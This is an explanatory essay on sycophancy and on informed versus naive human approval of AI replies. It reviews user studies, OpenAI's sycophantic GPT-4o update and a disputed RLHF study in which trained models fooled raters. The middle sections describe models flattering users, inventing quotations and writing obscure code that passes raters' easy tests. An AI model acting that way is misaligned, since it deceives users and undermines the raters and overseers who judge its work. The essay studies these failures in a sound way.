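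Raters can also like a style without endorsing it in every case. A rater who enjoys blunt criticism may think an assistant should be gentle about a nine-year-old's first poem.

### Writing the debriefing

Each question can influence the answer to the next. A rater who has just declared that assistants should be truthful may be embarrassed to admit enjoying flattery. One who has just identified an error may claim to have disliked the reply that contained it. The researcher can put the questions on separate pages, in a random order for each rater, and check whether the order changed the answers:

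- Which reply did you enjoy reading more, whether or not it was right?
- Which reply is more accurate?
- When people send a message like this, which kind of reply should an assistant give?

Each question should allow "no difference" and "not sure". The introduction can mention that people often give different answers to the three questions, so that raters don't feel obliged to be consistent. For a flattering wrong reply and a plain right one, the main patterns are these:

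| More accurate | Enjoyed more | Should give | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Flattering | Flattering | The rater doesn't believe the correction, so the verdict may still be a mistake |
| Plain | Plain | Plain | The rater has no taste for this flattery, and a naive verdict for it was probably a mistake |
| Plain | Flattering | Plain | The rater enjoys the flattery but does not endorse it |
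| Plain | Flattering | Flattering | The rater accepts the error for the sake of something else, such as kindness |
| Plain | Plain | Flattering | The rater thinks other people need gentler treatment |

A rater who endorses the flattering reply should then see a third reply that is both warm and accurate, as in the earlier test for raters like Tom, who cares more about tone than accuracy.

In the earlier worked example, 30 of 80 raters still chose the wrong answer after the correction, and perhaps 12 of them did not believe the correction. Suppose 11 of the other 18 say an assistant should give the plain reply. That leaves 7 raters who know the answer is wrong and endorse it anyway, far fewer than the 30 who still chose it.

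These answers are still self-reports, which experiments on choice blindness give reason to treat with caution. Asking what an assistant should do can also encourage raters to give the answer that sounds respectable. Someone who favours honesty in general may still find it unwelcome when a chatbot criticises their own budget.

### Approval from users who can't see accuracy

Naveed and Fain begin *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with this contrast. They cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, then test how people rate an assistant that puts truthfulness first.

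They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. Hidden instructions told the first to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the second to be gently agreeable, and the third to agree with the user even when that meant contradicting the facts. The fourth, the default, had no added instructions. In a test that repeatedly pressed the model to accept wrong answers, the accuracy-first persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6%, the gently agreeable persona with 44.7% and the extremely agreeable one with 8.7%. All four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions without pressure, so the gaps came from how easily each persona gave way rather than from differences in knowledge.

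In the first of two user studies, 200 people discussed three contested policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the personas. The accuracy-first persona averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Participants also found it less respectful than any of the others. The two agreeable personas' scores did not differ significantly from the default's on any of these measures.

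In the second study, 198 people revised emails using feedback from a persona. Those given the accuracy-first persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the gently agreeable one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

The ratings in the first study are naive because participants did not know which persona they had or how it had performed under pressure, and a debate about plastics gave them little chance to find out. Someone who gave the accuracy-first persona a 3 had not deliberately chosen respect over accuracy. Naveed and Fain caution that the result doesn't show people knowingly preferring incorrect answers.

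Participants may also have disliked the persona's tone. Its instructions were to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone.

Participants also became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first persona, against 3.6% with the default. Users might see this effect differently on reflection, since some people resent having their confidence shaken and others are later grateful for it. A researcher could show participants the accuracy results and ask them to rate their assistant again, while a control group rates again without seeing the results. Both groups could then choose a persona for their next task.

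### Agreeable advice, with and without a warning

Agreement is more tempting in personal advice than in policy debates, because the chatbot is judging the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

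Participants rated the approving replies about 9–15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more willing to use the approving chatbot again. Afterwards, they were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

Many participants described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a 2025 preprint of the research, Cheng and colleagues note that participants described the disapproving chatbot this way about as often. This suggests that many did not know they were being flattered. If they liked the approving chatbot because they thought it was impartial, their approval was based on a mistake that a debriefing might correct.

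The live experiment came very close to testing this. After participants gave their ratings, the researchers told them whether their chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree, and explained that its stance was not a real judgment of their behaviour. But the paper reports no second set of ratings. One more page of questions would have shown how many people still liked and trusted the approving chatbot after learning this.

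*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about their own conflicts. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first disclosed only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

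The banner that mentioned only AI made no detectable difference. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.15, a randomly chosen warned user would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen unwarned user about 54% of the time. The warnings did not reliably change how understood users felt, how right they thought they were, or whether they intended to repair the relationship.

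Warning users that a chatbot "may" flatter them is much weaker than telling them it just did, so this result doesn't establish that people want flattery even when they know about it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users may accept the general risk but doubt that it applies to them. The researchers also compared separate groups instead of asking the same users to reconsider, so their results don't show how individual judgments changed.

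The users still believed they were right, which is a further problem for asking what they endorse. Someone who trusts the chatbot less may still hold the opinion it encouraged, and may endorse supportive replies because they seem accurate. A debriefing could show each user how a chatbot with the opposite instructions responded to the same story, which would make it obvious that the approval came from the instructions.

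People also seem to like flattery only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Some consulted a standard chatbot, and others one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

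The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may give close to the amount of validation that users like best. Naveed and Fain's results fit this, since making the model more agreeable did not raise its ratings above those for its default behaviour. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot in their comparison, so some of the preference they found may be a dislike of being condemned.

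### Telling courtesy from agreement

A reply can express disagreement and still show that the user's view was taken into account, which psychologists call conversational receptiveness. If a user likes a bad poem, a receptive reply might begin with "I can understand why you like the poem" and then describe its flaws. A dismissive reply would call the poem bad and the user wrong to like it.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested whether people value this manner when the verdict stays the same. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and selected 100 replies concluding that the poster had. People wrote half of the replies, and AI models wrote the other half. An AI model then rewrote each reply to be more receptive without changing its conclusion. The average length hardly changed.

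Each of 200 participants judged five posts. They first rated whether the person asking was in the wrong, then compared the original reply with the rewrite, shown in random order. They rated the receptive versions of the human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.13 for the AI replies, which were more receptive to begin with. Participants also said they would rather take a personal problem to whoever wrote the receptive version.

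Among participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong, the gain for human replies was slightly larger, at 1.66 points. These participants had no reason to want that person excused, so sympathy is unlikely to explain why they preferred the gentler wording. The rewrites may also have been better written in other ways, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge. Reddit comments can also be harsh enough to make almost any polite version look good.

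Because both replies always reached the same verdict, the experiment can't show whether raters like agreement for its own sake. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues provides some evidence that they do. They varied approval and friendliness separately, and participants rated approving replies 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale, while a friendlier style made no reliable difference to perceived quality. But friendliness in that experiment meant the casual tone of a close friend, which a reply can have without showing any understanding of the user's position.

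A full test would vary both the verdict and how receptive the reply is. In an example with invented numbers, raters give these average scores out of 7:

| | Tells users they were right | Tells users they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Dismissive | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Courtesy adds 1.3 points to a reply's score, and agreeing with the user adds 0.5. Raters then learn facts that clearly put the user in the wrong, and score the replies again. If the agreement bonus falls to 0.1 while the courtesy bonus stays at 1.3, most of the raters' preference for agreement depended on not knowing those facts, but their preference for courtesy did not.

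Developers who act on such a result by making a model warmer could also make it agree with users more than raters would endorse. When Isley and colleagues simply told two AI models to be more receptive, the models also sided with users more often. Having a model reach its verdict first and then rewrite the wording avoided nearly all of this increase.

### How user approval carried the GPT-4o update

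OpenAI had to choose between liking and endorsement before it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, and the results suggested that these users liked it. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

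Users' ratings and usage showed whether they liked the model's answers, while the testers' job was to judge whether its behaviour fitted OpenAI's published principles, which discourage sycophancy. The testers' unease was therefore closer to a judgment of what an assistant should do, though a vague one, since they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

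OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement on the episode, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

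The episode shows that user approval can push a product in a direction its developer rejects. But OpenAI does not mention in its account telling users about the flattery and asking whether they still wanted it.

### Flattered users and paid raters

The approval that supported the GPT-4o update came from people the model was talking to, whereas a paid rater usually reads praise meant for someone else. If a chatbot calls Amir's budget brilliant, Amir enjoys the compliment. Lena, a paid rater, may notice the exaggeration more easily because she has no wish to believe it.

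Amir also knows things that Lena doesn't. He may have left out the rent because his aunt owns the building and charges him nothing. A user who asks about a personal conflict knows the other people involved, and a remark that looks like flattery to a rater may be a fair response to details from an earlier conversation. Paid raters are therefore better informed than users about some things but less informed about others.

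Raters also have to follow guidelines, often must judge every answer assigned, and may lose work for ignoring the instructions, while users press thumbs-up by choice, for any reason, and may leave most answers unrated. This could help explain why Chatbot Arena's users rewarded unwarranted agreement about morals and relationships more than other datasets' raters did.

A researcher could measure how much people's judgments of flattery depend on being the one flattered. Users would discuss their own work or conflicts with a chatbot, and, with their permission, a rater would read each conversation. Users and raters would answer the three debriefing questions before and after learning that the chatbot had been instructed to flatter. If users liked the replies much more than raters did at first, but the gap closed after the reveal, the users had probably taken the praise for an honest opinion.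 If the gap remained, users enjoyed being flattered even when they knew the chatbot was flattering them.

Here, developers need to ask both what the user's own assistant should do and what assistants in general should do. People may want encouragement from their own assistant but want assistants to be candid with everyone else. A developer who asked only the general question would miss this difference.

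### Warmth, or an appetite users would disown

Some people who understand that an assistant is flattering them will still like it. On one reading, this is a legitimate preference for warmth. Someone who has just lost a job may want an hour of encouragement before hearing what was wrong with their interview technique. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures sycophancy in personal advice, acknowledges that people may turn to a chatbot for emotional validation because it lacks the friction of dealing with other people. If they know what they are getting and would choose it again, a developer who removes it is overriding their choice.

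The other reading is that they have a preference they would rather not have, like someone who enjoys cigarettes but wants to quit. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, quotes a participant who found over months of use that the chatbot validated whatever they said. The participant said, "I don't want a sycophantic bot," but the months of use suggest that they were getting something from the chatbot.

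In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or replace their judgment with its own. In a separate collection of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of either received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. The researchers say the higher ratings could reflect a weakness of short-term feedback or a lasting human desire to defer.

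They also found users who regretted sending messages written by Claude and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". For these users, the first approval was a poor guide to what they later endorsed. But people who were happy had less reason to come back and say so, so the regrets don't show how common either reaction is.

To find out which reading fits a particular user, a researcher can ask for a decision that has consequences. A week after the debriefing, when the conversation is no longer fresh, users could choose how their assistant will behave for the next month. The options should include a warm assistant that still points out errors, because that may satisfy many people who like flattery. Users who enjoyed the flattering assistant and choose it again, knowing what it does, have endorsed the flattery, while those who switch to the warm assistant or a blunt one have rejected it and will go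 without it for a month.

The researcher should also record which users change the setting back. A user who chooses the candid assistant and later returns to the flattering one has expressed two preferences, and the researcher needs a theory of informed preference to decide which should count.

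## Testing whether feedback training makes raters easier to fool

In the comparisons so far, people judge a fixed set of answers. RLHF changes the answers, because training favours whatever earns approval. Raters could therefore make more mistakes after training than before, even if their skills have not changed.

Wen and colleagues tested this idea in a paper presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. When Sharma and colleagues tested raters on misconceptions, they told their model to deceive people. Wen's team tested whether ordinary feedback training would produce misleading answers without such an instruction, an effect they call "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended").

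### The tasks and the rewards

Wen's team chose two tasks where they could look up or compute whether an answer was right. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading questions that Pang and colleagues designed to be hard for hurried readers. Wen's team cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick an answer and write an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

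They trained small models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Each model first learned to imitate existing answers. RLHF then pushed it towards one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model, fitted to verdicts that raters in Khan and colleagues' debate research had given on answers and arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model, fitted to 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
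- For programming, a simple rule that gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to any other.

The programming rule stands in for human verdicts because the researchers had too few verdicts to train a reward model. It imitates the raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's rewards later correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters. The full set of tests, which measures whether a program is actually correct, correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

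### The raters' job

Thirty-five raters, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who cheated, were careless or did badly in a practice round, particularly reading raters who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining raters were probably more careful than a typical pool.

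Readers saw the story, the question, both options and the model's answer with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. An average story is about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long and takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so they could only search it. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the raters judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF. They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

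Raters earned more for correct verdicts. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure" or a wrong verdict at 75% confidence, and $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence.

This scheme encouraged programmers to overstate their confidence. One who thought a program had a 60% chance of working could expect 0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1 = $5.80 for claiming to be certain, $3.20 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen's team wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. Programmers still had a reason to pick the side they thought more likely, and the main results use only which side they picked. A verdict counts as approval if the rater was more than 50% confident that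 the answer was right, so "unsure" counts as a rejection.

### More approval without more correct answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
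| False positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. With the general reward, out of every 100 answers, raters approved 9.4 more, the model got 1.8 fewer right, and raters misjudged 7.4 more. These published changes imply that raters accepted about 9.3 more wrong answers and only 0.1 more right ones.

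Before RLHF, the raters' error rate was already above 40%, not far below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options. After training with the task-specific reward, their error rate was above 50%.

A few gullible raters could have produced this result, so Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models. Error rates were higher after RLHF for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in each setting, though barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten raters. Raters did not put less effort into judging the trained model. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

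### What the false positive rate counts

Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate rose by "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS. These figures are percentage points. On QuALITY, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, a relative increase of 59%.

They calculated the rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Without that restriction, the rate could rise even if no answer had become more convincing. Suppose that, in an invented example, a model gets 50 questions wrong before training, half of them through blatant errors and half through subtle ones. Raters accept 20% of the blatant errors and 60% of the subtle ones. Training then fixes 20 of the blatant errors and changes nothing else:

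| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant errors accepted | 5 of 25 | 1 of 5 |
| Subtle errors accepted | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

The rate rises by 13 points even though the model has only improved and raters spot each kind of error as well as before. On the 30 questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training, the rate stays at 53%, which correctly shows that the model's wrong answers did not become more persuasive.

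The restriction is especially useful on QuALITY. Each question has only two options, so two models that both got it wrong must have picked the same option, and any difference in acceptance comes from the argument. The programming comparison is less controlled because two wrong programs can fail in different ways. If one fails every test and the other fails only one unusual case, raters would accept the second more often.

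Restricting the count also has a drawback, because the rate measures how convincing the shared errors are but not how many errors the model makes in total. A model that made far fewer mistakes could have a higher false positive rate and still lead raters to accept fewer wrong answers overall.

It also leaves a small sample of about 100 shared errors in each setting, judging by how Wen and colleagues chose their questions. If each answer received one verdict, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 38 points for the 24.1-point rise, and from about 5 to 32 for the 18.3-point rise in programming. Repeated verdicts by the same ten programmers would widen the second interval. The increases are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain.

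### How the wrong answers won approval

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, and RLHF made the inventions more convincing. On a question about free-to-read journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations giving precise economic gains for Britain and Australia. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The real article was on the same screen, so a rater with enough time could have found that the quotations weren't in it.

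The trained model also argued more consistently. The starting model sometimes defended option A and then began arguing for option B, which made its errors easier to spot. After RLHF, it more often defended one option throughout, with an argument that looked logical but had a false step in the middle.

In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of a rater's tests. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there were any, and raters spotted the fault by reading the code. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such obvious fault, and a rater accepted it after it passed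 all five tests the rater wrote.

RLHF also made incorrect programs harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the short named pieces that divide up a program, and their branches and loops were more tangled. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on simple tests, which the reward had trained the model to pass. On one problem, raters caught the error in the starting model's program, which passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

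These examples also suggest what would have helped raters reach different verdicts. A tool that marked invented quotations would have exposed much of the false evidence, and a few harder tests would have exposed many of the flawed programs. An automatic detector might not be enough. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model.

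### Training on correctness instead

RLHF changes a model in many ways, so the researchers also needed to check that the flawed reward was responsible. As a control, they trained models with the same method but rewarded only true correctness. The reading model was rewarded for picking the right option, and the programming model for passing all the tests. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

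Correctness improved, while raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. This supports the view that the flawed rewards caused the earlier problems, and that the training method could improve a model when the reward was right.

The control is less informative for reading than for programming. Rewarding a model for choosing the right option does not train it to argue well, and raters often found its explanations unconvincing and answered "unsure". Since "unsure" counts as a rejection, weak arguments alone would lower the false positive rate. A closer comparison would use a reward model that also scores arguments and has the information to do so accurately.

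### Mistakes by design

In most rating tasks, raters choose the better answer, which leaves room for taste. Wen and colleagues instead asked raters only whether an answer was correct, and paid them more for judging correctly. Raters therefore had good reason to reject an argument they enjoyed but knew was wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer probably missed the error or guessed carelessly, rather than preferring the wrong answer. The study is therefore good evidence about mistakes, but it could not have found a preference for persuasive answers even if the raters had one.

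The reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena users, who choose the answer they like better, for any reason. It may reflect their taste for confident, well-organised arguments as well as their errors of judgment. The raters' false positives show that the trained model's arguments misled people who were trying to be accurate, but not whether the Arena users whose votes shaped the reward had also been fooled.

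The study also lacks informed judgments from the same raters. The ground truth on QuALITY comes from three to five readers who had no time limit, so the comparison resembles one between hurried and unhurried people. But those readers answered the questions without seeing the model's arguments, and some of them might also have accepted a clever argument for the wrong option if they had seen one. The study doesn't show how often more time would have kept the raters from being fooled.

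### The missing stories

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup could account for much of the effect. They had meant to build on the study but noticed odd behaviour when they re-ran its code.

For the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the story. Without the story, it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones and could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

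The model in training saw little more, because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified about 86–88% of them as insufficient. A model trained on such stories has little chance to learn the right answers, but it can learn to make a guess sound well supported.

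The model's odd behaviour fits this explanation. When Chandna's team repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen's team released already chose B 88.5% of the time. The original model's accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after it, close to chance. A rise in approval without any gain in correctness looks less surprising when the model usually couldn't have known the answer.

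The programming task had milder faults. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code that raters found hard to follow. But the reward came from running the programs, so it depended partly on whether they worked. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less, though that result also relies on a small group of raters and a reward made from two easy tests.

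### What happened when the model could read

Chandna's team then fixed the setup for one of the three settings, reading with the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because the model had to take in longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that matched the story from those that did not. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had fallen by about two points.

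To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories explain most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the text was still missing. This result doesn't support their claim that the original problem was "entirely" due to the missing text. The new model or the new instructions must have stopped the fall, but the team did not test them separately.

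The re-run also used a narrower definition of the problem than the original study. A training run counted as reward hacking, meaning the model exploited flaws in its reward, if the reward rose and accuracy fell. But a model could also mislead raters if its accuracy stayed flat while its arguments became more convincing. Testing for that requires human raters, and the re-run had none.

For the same reason, nobody knows how persuasive the repaired model's remaining errors are. At 72% accuracy, it gets 28 questions in 100 wrong, compared with 51 before training. Suppose that raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study. They would then accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training (51 × 0.467) and 20 afterwards (28 × 0.702). Raters would be more likely to accept any given error but would accept fewer errors overall. The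 re-run didn't measure the acceptance rate or the total number of accepted errors, and a developer would care about both.

### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Wen's team replied that the reward model's limits were part of the design. People with little time can't check a long article against every answer, and the team withheld the story to reproduce that. The first author pointed out that the raters in Khan and colleagues' debate research hadn't read the stories either. The team also argued that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited, and that using a flawed reward doesn't amount to training a model to deceive. They hadn't told their models to mislead people or set out to reward them for doing so.

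The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing, because a reader with three minutes can still search the story for a suspicious quotation, while the reward model did not have the story. Chandna and colleagues point out that Khan's raters had other help, including software that checked quotations and, in some conditions, an opposing debater. The reply also does less to explain why the model in training saw so little of the story, since raters' lack of time justifies weakening the judge but not hiding facts from the model that has to answer.

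Another complaint is that the original paper does not mention these choices. Its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the inputs for the model in training, which did see the beginning of it. Readers therefore could not have worked out what either model saw. Some took the setup to be ordinary. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about rewards, calls the study a "real-world demonstration" of how a flawed reward can change a model's behaviour.

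The dispute is about whether ordinary training produces models like these. On QuALITY, the evidence that it does is now weak, because a developer would normally let a model read the text it is asked about. The critique does not dispute the raters' verdicts. Raters who were trying to be accurate, and had a financial incentive to be, accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting ones. So whatever made the trained models persuasive, raters under time pressure can fail to notice that answers have become more convincing without becoming more correct.

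Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. They doubt that the study shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found more misleading language after RLHF, but its measures don't show whether people checking for correctness would accept more wrong answers. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction score, a 48% increase. In a test about shopping advice, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the original experiment with human raters after fixing its faults.

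### A more decisive experiment

A new study would first give the model everything it needs to answer correctly. It should give the reward model the same inputs as a real rater, including the story, and train it on verdicts that raters gave under a realistic time limit, so that its errors come from the raters and not from missing inputs. It should also train another copy of the model on verdicts from unhurried raters, with the same instructions and the same amount of data. If only the model trained on hurried verdicts became more misleading, haste would be the likely cause.

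The researchers should repeat each kind of training several times, because another run might produce a model with different habits. Wen's team compared one trained model with its starting model in each setting. Adding raters makes the result for a particular model more precise, but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

The study also needs to ask raters a question that allows for preference. For each question that the model gets wrong both before and after training, the researchers could pair each of its two wrong answers with the same plain correct one. Raters would say which answer in a pair is better and, separately, which is correct. Some would then receive the passage that settles the question, or a test that the program fails, while a control group would receive nothing. Everyone would judge the pair again.

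In an example with invented numbers, these are the shares of raters who call the wrong answer better:

| | Wrong answers from before training | Wrong answers from after training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Second verdict, re-asking control | 39% | 58% | 19 points |
| Second verdict, informed raters | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

Training initially made raters choose the wrong answers 20 percentage points more often. The increase was 19 points when control raters judged again without new information, but only 2 points among informed raters. The information therefore removed 17 of the 19 points, so nearly all of the added appeal depended on raters not knowing the answer was wrong. If informed raters had instead chosen the wrong answers 10% of the time before training and 27% after it, nearly all of the added appeal would have come from something raters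 like even when they know it comes with an error, such as a clear structure or a confident tone.

Such a study would need more verdicts than the original. With 100 second verdicts in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error on those 17 points would be about 16 points, so the result would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 400 in each group, the margin would fall to about 8 points.

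## Deciding whether an informed verdict is the rater's true preference

Comparing naive and informed verdicts shows whether information changed a rater's mind. Treating the informed verdict as the rater's true preference is a further assumption, which philosophers and economists have debated for decades.

### Why the informed verdict might be the standard

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi defines an informed preference as the one a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He gives the example of Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A is the best treatment, so Ron's informed preference is for A and his preference for B is mistaken. Harsanyi argues that ethics and welfare economics should rely on informed preferences, since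 these express a person's true interests.

A rater who chooses the reply about a yellow Sun because they think it is accurate is in Ron's position. Harsanyi's view also explains why false praise can be worth so little. He argues that people want actual money, success and respect, and would not settle for the illusion of having them even if it felt the same. Amir, whose café budget left out the rent, wants a café that makes a profit, and being told that it will make one is a poor substitute.

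This does not rule out an informed preference for flattery. Harsanyi holds that if a drug addict weighs the relevant facts carefully and decides either to quit or to carry on, that decision is the addict's informed preference. He also lets informed people decide how much weight to give pleasures that depend on false beliefs, though he presumes they will give such pleasures less weight. A user who knows that a chatbot praises everyone, thinks it over and still wants the praise would have an informed preference for it by his definition.

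Harsanyi excludes what he calls spurious preferences, including those that people talk themselves into because they seem fashionable or sophisticated. An informed rater who picks blunt criticism because it seems the serious choice may not want it at all. Harsanyi also regards informed preferences as theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. A verdict given after one correction is only evidence of what the rater would choose with all the relevant facts.

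The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar idea in a 1979 book. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, Brandt measured how well a life goes by how far it satisfies the desires of the person's ideal, fully informed self. But the informed self may want things that do not suit the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a proof has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

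Another philosopher, Peter Railton, avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning.

Railton's version suggests that it is better to ask informed raters which reply they would have wanted before they learned the facts. Once Amir knows about the rent, the error in the cheerful reply can no longer hurt him, so he might choose that reply because it is more pleasant to read. A rater who still prefers the flattering reply after seeing the correction may therefore do so only because the correction has made it harmless to him. If the researcher instead asks Amir which reply he would have wanted before he knew, he will probably choose the one that warned him. The developer needs this answer, because future users will not have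 seen the correction.

### Whether a fully informed self makes sense

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To make a fully informed comparison of two ways of living, a person would have to know what it is like to live each one. According to Gwern's reconstruction, Sobel considers two versions of the informed self. One lives the possible lives one after another, and its memories of earlier lives could change how the later ones feel. The other forgets each life before starting the next, so it may reach a different verdict in each life, and nobody has said how to combine the verdicts.

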